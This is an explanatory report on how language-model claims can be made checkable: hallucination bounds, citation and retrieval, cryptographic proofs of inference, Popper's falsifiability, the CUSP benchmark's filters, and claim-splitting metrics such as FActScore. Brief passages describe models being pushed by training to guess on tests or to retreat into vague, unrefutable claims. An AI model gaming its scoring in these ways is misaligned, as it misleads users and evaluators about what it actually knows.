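# Falsifiable and Verifiable Language Models

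## What it means to check a language model's claims

A language model is a computer program that continues text one small piece at a time. Its answers to questions usually contain statements about the world, some of which are false but read just like the true ones. Researchers who work on falsifiable and verifiable language models study whether developers can build these systems so that a reader or another program can check each statement as it arrives, rather than waiting for someone to audit it later.

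A *claim* is a statement that a model's output presents as true of the world and that is checked as a single unit. A *checker* is the person, program or model that decides whether a claim passes. A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would show it to be false. It is *verifiable* if a stated checker can confirm it with the evidence available to that checker. More generally, a claim is *checkable* if a stated checker can confirm or refute it with stated evidence and effort. None of these terms means "true". For example, "Marie Curie was born in Kraków" is checkable, but the check refutes it.

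### How a language model produces text

The model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words such as "ing". It takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example "The capital of Germany is", after which a well-trained model should put most of the probability on "Berlin". To write more than one token, the program picks one (the likeliest, in the simple scheme that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes), appends it to the input and runs again. The probability of a whole text is then a product:

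P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability that a particular token comes next, not that a sentence is true, and no term in the formula refers to a document.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers inside it. Large models have billions of them. Developers first set the weights by pretraining, in which they run the model over a huge body of text and adjust the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no "true/false" labels, only examples of fluent language. Still, the likely next word is often also the correct one. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, gives the example of a sentence about the year in which the Second Continental Congress signed the Declaration of Independence, where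 the likely next word is "1776". In other cases the context does not lead the model to the fact, and the same procedure produces a fluent but wrong word, which researchers call a hallucination.

Cleaner training text would not cure this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, assume training text with no errors in it at all and show that errors still follow. They compare writing valid statements with a seemingly easier task, sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones, on a test set that is half valid text and half randomly drawn errors. Any language model doubles as a sorter: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of possible errors. They then prove that

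err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_sort is the sorter's error rate, V and E are the sets of valid and invalid statements, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that the researchers argue is small after pretraining. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so no sorter can do well on those missing from the training text. A related bound implies that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, to give Kalai's birthday only if known. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

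The theorem applies to models fresh from pretraining, and it does not make false claims inevitable, since a model can answer "I don't know." It also does not address whether models give evidence for their claims. Curie's birthplace appears in so many texts that a current model will almost certainly get it right, but the reader still receives the answer without evidence. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (Mossel, 2026) explains that current models keep no mapping from passages they generate to the documents that supported them, and generally cannot recover one, though some researchers are trying to build such a link into the weights. Without that link, even a model that was never wrong would give readers no evidence with which to check its claims.

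### What developers add to the basic model

Everything that makes output checkable comes on top of next-token prediction, and a handful of techniques recur.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with answers that carry citations. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more probable. This method needs no example answers, but its results depend on how the attempts are scored. Kalai and colleagues blame much of the hallucination that survives this later training on tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess at a birthday then has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, so developers who optimise for such tests end up with models that guess.

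Retrieval changes the model's input but not its weights. A search component fetches documents while the model is answering and places them alongside the question, so the model can base its answer on them. However, *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) notes that the standard design, retrieval-augmented generation, gives no references unless developers extend it to do so.

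Two further tools can check a claim. The first, an entailment model, estimates whether a passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must accept the claim. "Born 7 November 1867 in Warsaw" entails "born in Warsaw in 1867", but the reverse is not true because the shorter statement does not give the day. Working systems usually apply a looser test and estimate whether a typical reader of the passage would infer that the claim is most likely true. The second tool is a general language model used as a judge. It receives the answer and some criteria in ordinary words, and returns a score or a verdict. Judges are popular because changing the task only takes a new instruction. But a judge's verdict also needs checking, because it is generated text like the answer it grades.

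### Four sentences about Marie Curie

Suppose someone asks a model about Marie Curie and gets this:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won Nobel Prizes in physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911. She is widely regarded as the most important woman in the history of science. Her discoveries probably saved more lives than they ended.

The opening sentence is easy to check. The Nobel Prize website's page on her 1911 award, *Marie Curie*, lists her birth on 7 November 1867 in Warsaw, then in the Russian Empire, and a reader who trusts the site needs no other source.

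The sentence about the prizes contains two claims, and a model could get one right and the other wrong, so a checker has to split it first. Both dates are correct, and Curie did win both prizes. She was the sole winner in 1911, but the site's page on the 1903 physics prize, also titled *Marie Curie*, lists her share as one quarter. A reader who took "won" to mean that she won both alone would be wrong about 1903, and the checker must decide whether the sentence is misleading.

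The words "widely regarded" make the claim one about people's opinions, and the evidence for it is weaker. The British Society for the History of Science, in *Marie Skłodowska Curie voted most significant woman in world history*, reports a BBC History magazine poll in which ten experts drew up a shortlist of 100 women and readers ranked Curie first. The poll gives the claim some support, but it was about world history, not the history of science, and the voters were readers of one magazine. It is also hard to say what result would have refuted the claim, because nobody has fixed how many people, or which people, must hold a view for it to be "widely" held.

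The last sentence compares two totals that no register records. ITV's *Marie Curie named the most 'world-changing' woman in history in new poll* (2018) credits her discoveries with launching effective cures for cancer and helping the development of X-rays in surgery. The Nobel Prize site's *Marie Curie* adds that she organised mobile X-ray teams in the First World War, but organising a medical service is not a discovery, so it is unclear whether the lives those teams saved count. The deaths are harder to count, because it is unclear whether to include those from radiation exposure or nuclear weapons. It is also unclear how much other scientists would have found a few years later anyway. The word "probably" adds another difficulty, because a single case cannot show a probability to be wrong. One can test stated probabilities over many claims, but this claim doesn't give a number.

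### The argument for checkability by design

The hope behind this research is that a model's output can come in a form that makes errors easy to catch. As an argument it has five premises:

1. The output divides into claims, each with definite conditions under which it would be false.
2. Developers can arrange for evidence to accompany each claim.
3. The evidence bears on the claim it accompanies.
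4. Checking the claim against the evidence costs less than finding the answer afresh.
5. Somebody checks.

If all five hold, false claims come to light in ordinary use, and nobody has to commission an audit. Each of them fails somewhere.

Vague and evaluative language doesn't divide neatly into claims that are true or false. It is hard to say what would make "widely regarded" false, and at least as hard for much advice and speculation. It may also be impossible to attach evidence to a claim when no document states it, as with the claim about lives saved and lost, or when the model produced it from its weights with no source at hand.

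The evidence a model attaches to a claim can also fail to support it. If the model cited the BBC History poll for Curie's standing in the history of science, the link would work and the page would be real and on topic, but the poll would not support the sentence as written. Measures of citation quality exist largely to detect this problem.

Checking a claim can take as much effort as finding the answer independently, even with a citation. For Curie's birth date, opening the cited page takes about as long as searching from scratch, so the citation saves the reader very little time. For a claim that rests on a whole book, a citation without a page number may save none. Answers that come with a formal proof are easier to check, because a program can verify the proof mechanically even when it was very hard to find. Verification also depends on somebody doing the checking, which doesn't happen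 when readers accept an answer without opening its sources. Software can check for them, but only claims that software can decide.

The argument doesn't require the model to have relied on the evidence it presents. A page can support the birth date even if the model produced the date from its weights and found the page afterwards. This is harmless for a reader who only wants the date, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know why the model gave that answer, or whether the answer would change if the page changed.

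### Two other subjects with similar names

Cryptographers also call language models "verifiable", but in a different sense. A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted model cannot tell which model produced the reply. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes verifiable inference as a server attaching evidence that the output equals F(W, x, r). Here W is a set of weights fixed in advance by a public commitment, a kind of fingerprint, x is the prompt, and r is a random seed that the server did not choose. Solberg's system proves this for a 32-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens, the proof takes 92.5 seconds to make, 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens, and costs 6.4 cents at public prices. The system also requires an exact integer version of the model, whose top-ranked token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions on a standard test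 text. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg compares with Sable, covers a model of about 400 billion parameters and keeps the weights hidden, but by default each of its proofs checks a single token.

These guarantees cover which computation took place, but they don't show that the model's claim about Marie Curie is true. The proof would have been just as valid if the model had wrongly given her birthplace as Kraków.

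Some researchers are trying to prove how a developer trained a model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the long-term aim as supporting claims about the data, constraints and computation that went into training. This is much harder than proving a single reply because training is long, stateful and often randomised. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes of proving for each training step of VGG-11, an image network far smaller than a modern language model. The paper calls that approach impractical for large language models and proves something narrower. The developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then picks test sequences, and the developer proves what score the weights reach on them. This comes closer to checking claims, since the auditor could pick factual questions, but the proof would cover only the score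 on the whole set and leave each answer as uncertain as before.

"Falsifiable" can also describe people's claims about language models. Mossel argues that when scientists claim that these models reason or discover new science, their claims fail Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific statement be refutable. The January version of the argument, *The Refutability Gap* (2026), lists the obstacles: outsiders cannot search the training data to see whether a "discovery" was already in it, companies keep updating the models, and researchers publish neither their full transcripts nor their failed attempts. Mossel proposes releasing the training code, the data, the model and the transcripts. This report instead concerns the statements in the models' own output.

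### The size of the field

Schreieder and colleagues offer the best count of the work on linking generated text to evidence. They screened 805 papers from a February 2025 search and kept 134, of which 28 date from 2023 and 96 from 2024. The yearly number more than tripled between those years, so the total describes the field only as of that search. It also covers only citation, attribution and quotation, which leaves out most work on formal proofs and on stated probabilities.

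Approaches to attribution differ mainly in where the evidence comes from. *Parametric* approaches rely on what training has stored in the weights, and *non-parametric* approaches bring in outside sources while the model is answering. The survey counts 25 parametric approaches and 126 non-parametric ones, with some papers using both. Of the parametric work, 72% only tests how well existing models attribute their output unaided; few researchers have changed the model or its training data to improve attribution. Among the non-parametric approaches, 58% fetch documents before the model writes, 18% look for sources after it has answered, 20% use documents the user supplies, and 4% let the model decide when to search as it writes.

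That imbalance makes practical sense, because a reader can open a fetched page but can't read a model's weights. Measurement is a bigger problem. The survey found 300 different metrics and only two evaluation frameworks in repeated use. It groups the metrics into seven dimensions, including attribution, correctness and fluency, but none covers how long a person needs to check a claim or whether anyone checks it.

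## When a statement can be shown false

The argument for checkability starts from the premise that a model's output divides into claims, each with definite conditions under which it would be false. In the 1920s and 1930s, philosophers tried to work out which sentences have such conditions. They were concerned with science, but anyone who writes rules for an automatic checker faces much the same problem.

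### Verifiability and falsifiability

The logical positivists, a movement of philosophers based mainly in Vienna and Berlin, tied the meaning of a sentence to whether it could be tested. According to the encyclopedia article *Verifiability Principle*, Friedrich Waismann first stated this principle explicitly in 1930, and A. J. Ayer was among those who adopted it. Ayer brought it to English readers in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). Carl Hempel's careful wording, in *Problems and changes in the empiricist criterion of meaning* (1950), is that a sentence makes a meaningful assertion only if it is analytic (true by its meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried"), self-contradictory, or at least in principle testable by experience.

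The positivists required only that a statement be verifiable in principle, meaning that verification had to be logically possible, even if nobody had a procedure for carrying it out. Ayer thought that most metaphysics still failed this test. A University of Notre Dame handout (2011) quotes his verdict that philosophers who tried to describe a reality beyond experience had laboured to produce nonsense.

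Karl Popper proposed a different test in *Logik der Forschung* (1934; published in English in 1959 as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he counted a theory as scientific if some possible observation is incompatible with it. He wanted to separate science from non-science, and he granted that unscientific theories could be meaningful and even enlightening. Einstein's theory of relativity implied that light bends towards massive bodies. Eddington tested this in 1919, and a different result would have refuted the theory. But Popper could think of no human behaviour that would contradict the psychoanalytic theories of Freud or Adler.

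The encyclopedia entry *Falsifiability* describes a simple model in which a scientist deduces a checkable prediction O from a hypothesis H. If O is false, H is false too, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. H passes the test if O is true, but it could still fail a later one.

The amount of evidence for a theory doesn't determine whether the theory can be shown false. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper gives the example of astrology, which has a huge mass of observations from horoscopes and biographies but still falls short of scientific standards. Similarly, a language model's answer can include ten citations without ruling out any possible observation.

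### What finite observation can settle

A checker can make only finitely many observations, so what it can establish about a claim depends on the claim's logical form. The table applies when nobody can list every raven or substance.

| Form | Example | Can finite observation confirm it? | Can finite observation refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About one place and time | There is a white raven in this cage now | Yes | Yes |
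| Universal | All ravens are black | No | Yes |
| Existential | There is a white raven somewhere | Yes | No |
| Mixed | Every substance has a solvent | No | No |

Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain Popper's asymmetry with the universal claim "all ravens are black". A single white raven refutes it, but no number of black ravens can prove it. Existential claims work the other way round. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that failing to find a unicorn in one place does not refute "unicorns exist", because there may be one elsewhere.

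A statement of the mixed form, such as "every substance has a solvent," can be neither proved nor refuted by a finite number of observations. If a chemist has a lump that no liquid has dissolved so far, the claim survives, because the next liquid might work. To refute it, the chemist would have to show that no liquid dissolves the lump, which is itself a universal claim. Finding a solvent for every substance in the laboratory would not prove the claim either, because the next substance might have none.

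Popper used the asymmetry against the positivists. If meaningful statements must be conclusively verifiable, "unicorns exist" is allowed but "all swans are white" is excluded, even though scientific laws have the same form. His own criterion excludes "unicorns exist" instead. To test theories, he relied on "basic statements" of the form "there is an X at Y", which other people can also test and which can be refuted because they specify a place.

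A universal statement can also be verified when it covers a closed list. "Marie Curie was the only woman to win the physics prize before 1963" is universal in form, but the list of laureates is short and public, so a reader can check every name. Much of what people ask language models concerns particular people, places and dates, where the asymmetry between verifying and falsifying matters little. It matters more when a model generalises ("this drug has no interactions") or reports that something exists without saying where.

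### Why a failed test doesn't settle the matter

The deduction from H to O is almost never as simple as the model suggests. Buchholz and Raidl trace the objection to the physicist Pierre Duhem, and they quote the philosopher W. V. Quine, who wrote that any statement "can be held true come what may" if we change enough of our other beliefs. A prediction usually follows from the hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions A about instruments, conditions and other theories:

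(H and A) implies O

If the prediction O is false, it follows only that the hypothesis H or the auxiliary assumption A is false. For example, Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and Newton's theory of gravitation predicted a different rate from the one astronomers measured. Some of them kept the theory and posited an unseen planet, Vulcan, to account for the difference, but nobody ever found such a planet.

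When a checker tests a model's claim against a source, the result also depends on assumptions about the source and the checker. Suppose the claim is "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and the page the checker consults gives Kraków as the birthplace. This refutes the claim only if the page is about the same Marie Curie, its author got the city right, and the software read the text correctly.

Popper replied that nobody can question everything at once. Scientists take some background knowledge for granted while they test the rest, but they can reopen it if they suspect that it is causing the trouble. Repeated tests usually show where the fault lies. Imre Lakatos refined Popper's view, as Buchholz and Raidl describe, by adding a rule for telling honest repairs from evasions. Under this rule, a new auxiliary assumption is acceptable if it adds empirical content. Suppose someone defends a false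 birthplace by claiming that a clerk forged the register. This repair is acceptable if it gives investigators something new to look for, such as similar handwriting in other suspect entries, but it is an evasion if it only protects the claim.

I think this reply is good enough for most factual claims, but the observations that refute a claim can themselves be tested, and so can the observations used to test those. Popper accepted that the process has to stop somewhere and that people decide where. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his comparison with a jury, which follows agreed rules to reach a verdict that a higher court can still overturn. He also asked scientists to agree beforehand on which observations would count as a refutation. For a language model, somebody has to decide on the trusted sources and the standard of proof before the checking starts, or a dispute over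 a claim can go on forever.

### Joining a testable claim to an untestable one

Suppose a model writes, "Marie Curie won the physics prize in 1903, and her life expressed the spirit of her age." The sentence is falsifiable because a reliable record with no such prize would refute it, even though its second half is untestable. An observation that contradicts A also contradicts "A and B", whatever B is. Philosophers call this the tacking problem, because anyone can get an untestable statement past the falsifiability criterion by tacking it on to a testable one. Verifiability has a similar flaw with "or", since whatever confirms A also confirms "A or B".

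Splitting a compound sentence and testing each half separately can expose an untestable claim, such as one about the spirit of the age, but it fails for statements that have observable consequences only in combination. Neither "radium gives off rays that nobody can see" nor "such rays fog photographic plates" has observable consequences by itself. Together they imply that a plate left beside radium will fog, but a checker that tested them separately would reject both.

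A more careful rule would require that "A and B" rule out something that A alone allows. The statement about fogged plates meets this requirement, but the one about the spirit of the age does not. However, a writer can make the second statement meet it by adding "if her life expressed the spirit of her age, this plate will fog". Together, the two statements about the spirit of the age predict a fogged plate, which neither predicts alone.

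A model is unlikely to write a sentence as perverse as that one, but whether a passage counts as falsifiable still depends on how the checker divides it into claims. Logic doesn't determine where to divide it, so systems that extract claims from a model's answer have to choose.

### How much a claim rules out

Falsifiability also comes in degrees. Popper's own illustration, which Buchholz and Raidl retell, compares two hypotheses about a law of nature: that its graph is a straight line, and that it is a parabola or some other curve of the second degree. In algebra:

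y = a + bx

y = a + bx + cx²

Every straight line is a special case of the second formula, with c set to zero. So anything that refutes the second hypothesis also refutes the first, but not the reverse. With exact measurements, three points can refute the straight line. Refuting the second hypothesis takes at least four points, because some curve of the second formula passes through any three points with different x-values.

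The same ordering applies to ordinary claims. "Curie was born in 1867" entails "Curie was born in the 1860s", which entails "Curie was born in the nineteenth century". Each step down the list rules out less. It is also more probable, or at least no less so, because whenever A entails B,

P(A) ≤ P(B)

Popper concluded that science should look for theories with high content rather than the most probable ones. Such theories are improbable before anyone tests them, and science should test them severely in the hope that they come close to the truth. Logic alone can rank two claims by content only when one entails the other, so it cannot rank "born in Warsaw" against "won a prize in 1903".

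Training a model only by penalising refuted claims favours vague answers and answers that make no claims. Suppose developers deduct one point for each claim that a checker refutes, and the checker catches every false claim. If the model's evidence makes it 40% likely that Curie was born in 1867, 95% likely that she was born in the 1860s and 99.9% likely that she was born in the nineteenth century, the expected penalties are 0.6 points for the year, 0.05 for the decade and 0.001 for the century. "Curie was born at some point" incurs no penalty, and neither does "her life expressed the spirit of her age", which no checker can refute. An answer with no claims also incurs no penalty, and adding claims can only raise the risk of one.

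If developers reward a model only for never being refuted, it will drift towards vague or trivial claims, to the extent that training finds the best strategy. Kalai and colleagues described the opposite pressure, which comes from tests that reward guessing. To counter vagueness, developers have to reward content as well, so that a precise claim that is not refuted scores higher than a vague one. Deciding how large this reward should be is harder, and it depends on how sure the model is.

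Near misses might also deserve partial credit, since 1866 is a better answer than 1766. Popper tried to define closeness to the truth in general. He counted one theory as closer than another if it has more true consequences without having more false ones, or fewer false ones without losing any true ones. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý showed independently that this definition cannot rank two false theories. Suppose a false theory has a false consequence f, and we add a true statement t that did not follow from it before. The enlarged theory also implies "f and t", which is false and new. So adding a new truth to a false theory always adds at least one false consequence. Dates and quantities avoid the problem because they have a natural measure of distance, which most claims lack.

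### One benchmark's rules against vagueness

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns these ideas into working rules for CUSP, a benchmark that tests whether models can forecast scientific results. CUSP draws on 4,760 results published between January 2024 and March 2026. A language model, GPT-4o, rewrote their abstracts as questions such as "By December 2025, will a method achieve X?", and a second model, Grok-3, removed those that nobody could score.

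Under Grok-3's instructions, a statement counts as falsifiable if a third party could decide yes or no without guessing. For example, "Achieves 72.4% accuracy on MMLU" qualifies (MMLU is a standard exam for language models). Comparisons are allowed if they can be checked, so "Better than previous methods" qualifies only if there is a stated way to measure "better".

Of 4,766 candidate yes/no questions, 2,755 passed the filter. Vagueness doesn't explain every rejection, since some questions failed because they misreported the abstract. All 59 questions from public leaderboards passed, as expected for claims that consist of a score on a named test. Of the 495 questions from the journal *Cell*, 230 passed.

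Human evaluators applying the same criteria as Grok-3 sometimes disagreed with it. One kept a question about "state-of-the-art performance on multimodal benchmarks", which Grok-3 had removed because it named no benchmark or threshold. Another removed a question about exceeding 55.7% on a named benchmark, which Grok-3 had kept. Wu and colleagues found that Grok-3 was more rigorous on average than the human evaluators, and these examples support that. In a sample of 200 results, human evaluators endorsed 93.7% of the yes/no questions that the filter had kept, though a checker's judgement about what is vague can still be disputed.

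CUSP's rules are also narrower than Popper's criterion. An earlier filter, which selected for claims that are easy to score, rejected a paper in *Science* on elephant whiskers because its abstract offered no concrete experimental result or measurable quantity. But the abstract makes a falsifiable claim. It describes whiskers that run from a thick, stiff, porous base to a thin, soft, dense tip, and a sample of whiskers with stiff tips would count against that.

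The questions with the answer "no" have a more serious problem. CUSP produces them by raising a number or adding a condition until the abstract no longer supports the claim. One abstract reports electromagnetic shielding of about 70 decibels at a thickness of one micrometre. The altered question is whether a method will reach 75 decibels by October 2025, and the official answer is "no". But "a method will reach 75 decibels" is an existential claim, and one group's report of 70 doesn't show that no other laboratory reached 75.

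In another case the altered question adds a condition about catalyst particles below two nanometres. The abstract gives no such limit, but the theory it describes covers nanoparticles and even single atoms, so the altered claim may well be true. Wu and colleagues count GPT-5.4's "yes" as an error. The six models they tested scored near chance on yes/no questions. That score averages the original and altered versions, so doubtful labels may explain part of the result.

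The researchers attach a source, a criterion and a date to forecasts whose outcome is still unknown. A question about carbon dioxide emissions in 2027, for example, resolves when the International Energy Agency publishes its figure in 2028. This is close to Popper's requirement that the conditions of refutation be fixed in advance. One of their examples, however, has no fixed date. It asks which drug will be the first designed primarily by AI to win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, and it resolves "upon first qualifying FDA approval", so it will stay open indefinitely if no such drug is approved.

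### Hard cases

The claim "Experts widely regard Curie as the most important woman in the history of science" can be shown false even though "widely" has no exact threshold. If a survey of 500 historians of science found two who agreed, the claim would be false on any reasonable reading, and if 450 agreed, it would be true. Between those extremes, the answer depends on what the reader takes "widely" to mean. A research team could run such a survey, but an ordinary reader can only look for an existing one, which may have asked a different question.

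The claim "This drug may help some patients" is hard to show false. A trial that finds no average benefit doesn't refute it, because a few patients could have improved while others got worse. Examining patients one by one doesn't settle it either, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug over the same period. "May" weakens the claim further, so a model that writes this sentence runs almost no risk of being shown wrong. A trial team could test a more specific claim, though at great expense: "In adults with this condition, recovery within a month is at least ten percentage points more common with the drug than with a placebo." A reader could then check the claim against the published trial. Even here the evidence is statistical, and as Buchholz and Raidl note, Popper's scheme doesn't extend directly to claims about probabilities.

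Advice such as "Take the train rather than drive" isn't offered as true of the world, so it is not a claim by the definition used here. But it depends on claims, such as that the train is faster at that hour, which a traveller can test with a timetable and a traffic forecast. Whether the time saved is worth the fare depends on what the traveller wants. The positivists met this problem in ethics. The University of Notre Dame handout explains that their criterion often led them towards emotivism, the view that moral statements have some meaning other than stating facts. A checker can test the factual parts of advice without taking a side on emotivism, and leave the choice to the person making it.

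Nobody can rerun history to test the counterfactual "if Curie had not isolated radium, another chemist would have done so within five years", but evidence can still count against it. If a historian searched the notebooks of rival laboratories and found that nobody else was working on the problem, that would weaken the claim considerably without refuting it. Other counterfactuals are easy to test. A programmer can test "if the input had been negative, this function would have raised an error" by running the function on a negative number, provided that the rest of the program's state can be restored.

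A prediction without a deadline can be confirmed but never refuted. One example is "A model that isn't a transformer will one day top the MMLU-Pro leaderboard." (The transformer is the design behind most current language models.) However long we wait, this could still come true later. CUSP includes a version with a deadline of December 2028. Anyone with access to the leaderboard's history can confirm that version as soon as it comes true, but can refute it only after the deadline.

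**Fiction.** "Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street" is false as a claim about London's past residents but true as a claim about Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, which any reader with the books can check. When a model writes a new story, most of the sentences in it are not claims. A checker that evaluates one of those sentences outside the story can end up refuting something that nobody asserted.

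Programs often run several sequences of instructions, called threads, at once. "This code is thread-safe" means that the code gives correct results however the computer interleaves its threads. Because the claim covers every possible interleaving, one bad run counts against it, but even a thousand good runs don't prove it. Two threads of 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and two threads of 20 steps each in about 138 billion. Tests cover a tiny fraction of these, although a formal proof could cover them all.

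Refuting a statement can also be difficult. A failure may appear once and never again, and Popper held that single occurrences nobody can reproduce have no significance for science. Duhem's point also applies, because the fault could lie in a library or the test program. Programmers with time, the code, and a precise statement of what "correct" means for that code are best placed to find out where the fault lies.

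A model's report about its own reasoning is a claim about a computation, and it is as falsifiable as any other claim about events. Suppose a model answers a sum and adds, "I got this by adding the tens first and then the units." The reader can check the sum but can't see the computation. Researchers who have the model's weights can intervene on its internal states, and outsiders can sometimes learn something by changing the input and watching how the answer changes. For the person reading the answer, the report is nearly worthless as evidence, however plausible it sounds, because the same system produced both the answer and the explanation.

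### Checkable by whom, with what, at what cost

In most of these cases the wording of the claim settles only part of the matter. The rest depends on who is checking and what they have in front of them. That suggests a definition with three variables:

A claim is checkable for a checker K with evidence E and budget B if K can confirm or refute it by examining E without exceeding B, and other competent checkers in the same position would reach the same verdict.

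The last condition excludes a checker that decides by tossing a coin. It comes from Popper's demand that different people be able to test a basic statement. It doesn't guarantee that the verdict is right, since competent checkers can share a mistake or a bad source.

A reader can check Curie's birth date in a minute on the Nobel Prize website, but not without an internet connection or a reference book. A programmer with a test suite and an afternoon might refute the claim about thread safety but could not confirm it. Anyone who calls a claim checkable should therefore say whether the person checking could confirm it, refute it, or do both. Otherwise people start to treat "no test has failed" as confirmation.

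Unlike relative checkability, Popper's falsifiability belongs to the statement itself and stays the same whoever reads it. "On the day Curie was born, an even number of fish were swimming in the Vistula at Warsaw" will always be falsifiable because it rules out a possible observation, even though no checker alive today has the evidence to test it. A claim can lose its relative checkability when a website goes offline or a publisher puts up a paywall, even if its wording stays the same. Relative checkability is therefore a poor guide to what is scientific, but a better guide to what a reader can do with a model's answer.

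Popper called the difficulties of inductive logic insurmountable, and he rejected even the milder view that induction makes a conclusion reliable or probable. However many tests a theory had survived, he would call it only corroborated. A reader who marks Curie's birth date as confirmed because a reputable page gives it applies a much lower standard. The reader is trusting the page, and will accept a false claim if the page is wrong. Nearly all practical fact-checking accepts this risk, and I don't see how it could avoid it.

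Finally, the definition doesn't account for how much a claim rules out. "Curie was born in the nineteenth century" is at least as checkable as "Curie was born on 7 November 1867", so a model could raise its share of checkable claims by making vaguer ones like the first. Anyone who scores models on checkability has to measure separately how much their claims rule out.

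## Dividing a text into checkable claims

A checker works on one claim at a time, but a model answers in paragraphs. Most current systems use another language model to turn those paragraphs into a list of claims, guided by written instructions and a few worked examples. This step determines the number of claims, their content, and which statements go unchecked.

### Four steps and several scores

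The extractor first selects the sentences that assert something about the world, which removes greetings, questions and instructions. All four sentences about Marie Curie pass. It then rewrites each sentence to make sense on its own without changing its meaning, which researchers call *decontextualization*. Here "she" becomes "Marie Curie" and "her discoveries" becomes "Marie Curie's discoveries". Next it splits compound sentences, so the one about the prizes becomes one claim about physics and another about chemistry. Finally, it discards what the checker couldn't settle, most obviously the sentence about lives saved and ended, because no register records either total. Some systems change the order of these steps or combine them all in one instruction.

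Suppose the checker has only the Nobel Prize website, and the site confirms the details of Curie's birth and prizes but neither of the last two sentences. The table compares two ways of dividing the answer.

| Sentence | One event or state per claim | One piece of information per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | Born in Warsaw in 1867 | Born in Warsaw; born in 1867 |
| Prizes | Won the physics prize in 1903; won the chemistry prize in 1911 | Won a physics prize; won a prize in 1903; won a chemistry prize; won a prize in 1911 |
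| Reputation | Widely regarded as the most important woman in the history of science | The same |
| Lives | Discoveries probably saved more lives than they ended | The same |
| Confirmed | 3 of 5 (60%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |

Both divisions are defensible, but their scores differ by 15 percentage points even though nobody disagrees about the facts. If the extractor discards the sentence about lives, the scores rise to 75% and 86%. If it also discards the sentence about Curie's reputation as too vague, both scores rise to 100%.

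### Atomic facts

The finer division follows FActScore, a metric that Min and colleagues published in 2023 and tested on biographies written by language models. As *OpenFActScore* (2025) explains, it breaks a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain a single piece of information, and checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia:

FActScore = (atomic facts that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in the text)

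With small units, the checker doesn't have to call a sentence "partly supported". But the formula depends on strong assumptions: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself.

Dividing a text into atomic facts also requires a rule for when a fact is atomic, and the literature has no rigorous one. *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", which an extractor could keep whole or split into separate claims about her medal, the venue and the date. Splitting could go much further. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) start from a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York and arrive at "California exists".

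In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) based a method for dividing text into claims on the philosopher Bertrand Russell's view that atomic facts are properties of individuals or relations between them. They divided 21 example sentences by hand on this principle and gave them to a language model to imitate. They then ran this method and five others on the same biographies of 500 people, generated by 12 models. The Russellian method produced an average of 42.3 claims per biography that the original sentences supported, compared with 20.0 for the method that produced the fewest. The same biographies received different FActScores depending on the method used.

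Some of that variation came from mistakes. One method, based on grammatical analysis, turned a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". A checker would mark this false, and the error would count against the model that wrote the biography. Wanner and colleagues recommend deleting any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. With their own method of dividing text, this removes 1.2 of every 43.5 claims. Deleting unsupported claims doesn't help in choosing between two accurate divisions of the same text.

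### Leaving out what nobody can check

Biographies consist almost entirely of factual statements, but many other answers don't. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) object in *VERISCORE* that FActScore extracts claims from everything, including opinions and similes. SAFE, a later system that checks claims with Google searches, does the same. Their metric, VeriScore, extracts only "verifiable claims", each of which describes a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It therefore keeps "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as one claim. To resolve pronouns, the extractor also reads up to three sentences before the current one and one after it.

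To see whether the restriction worked, Song and colleagues ran the extractor on model responses to different kinds of prompt. It found 2.31 claims per sentence in continuations of recent non-fiction books, 2.08 in biographies and only 0.03 in stories. The stories averaged 34 sentences, so the extractor found about one claim per story. That is roughly the right result, since few sentences in a story are claims.

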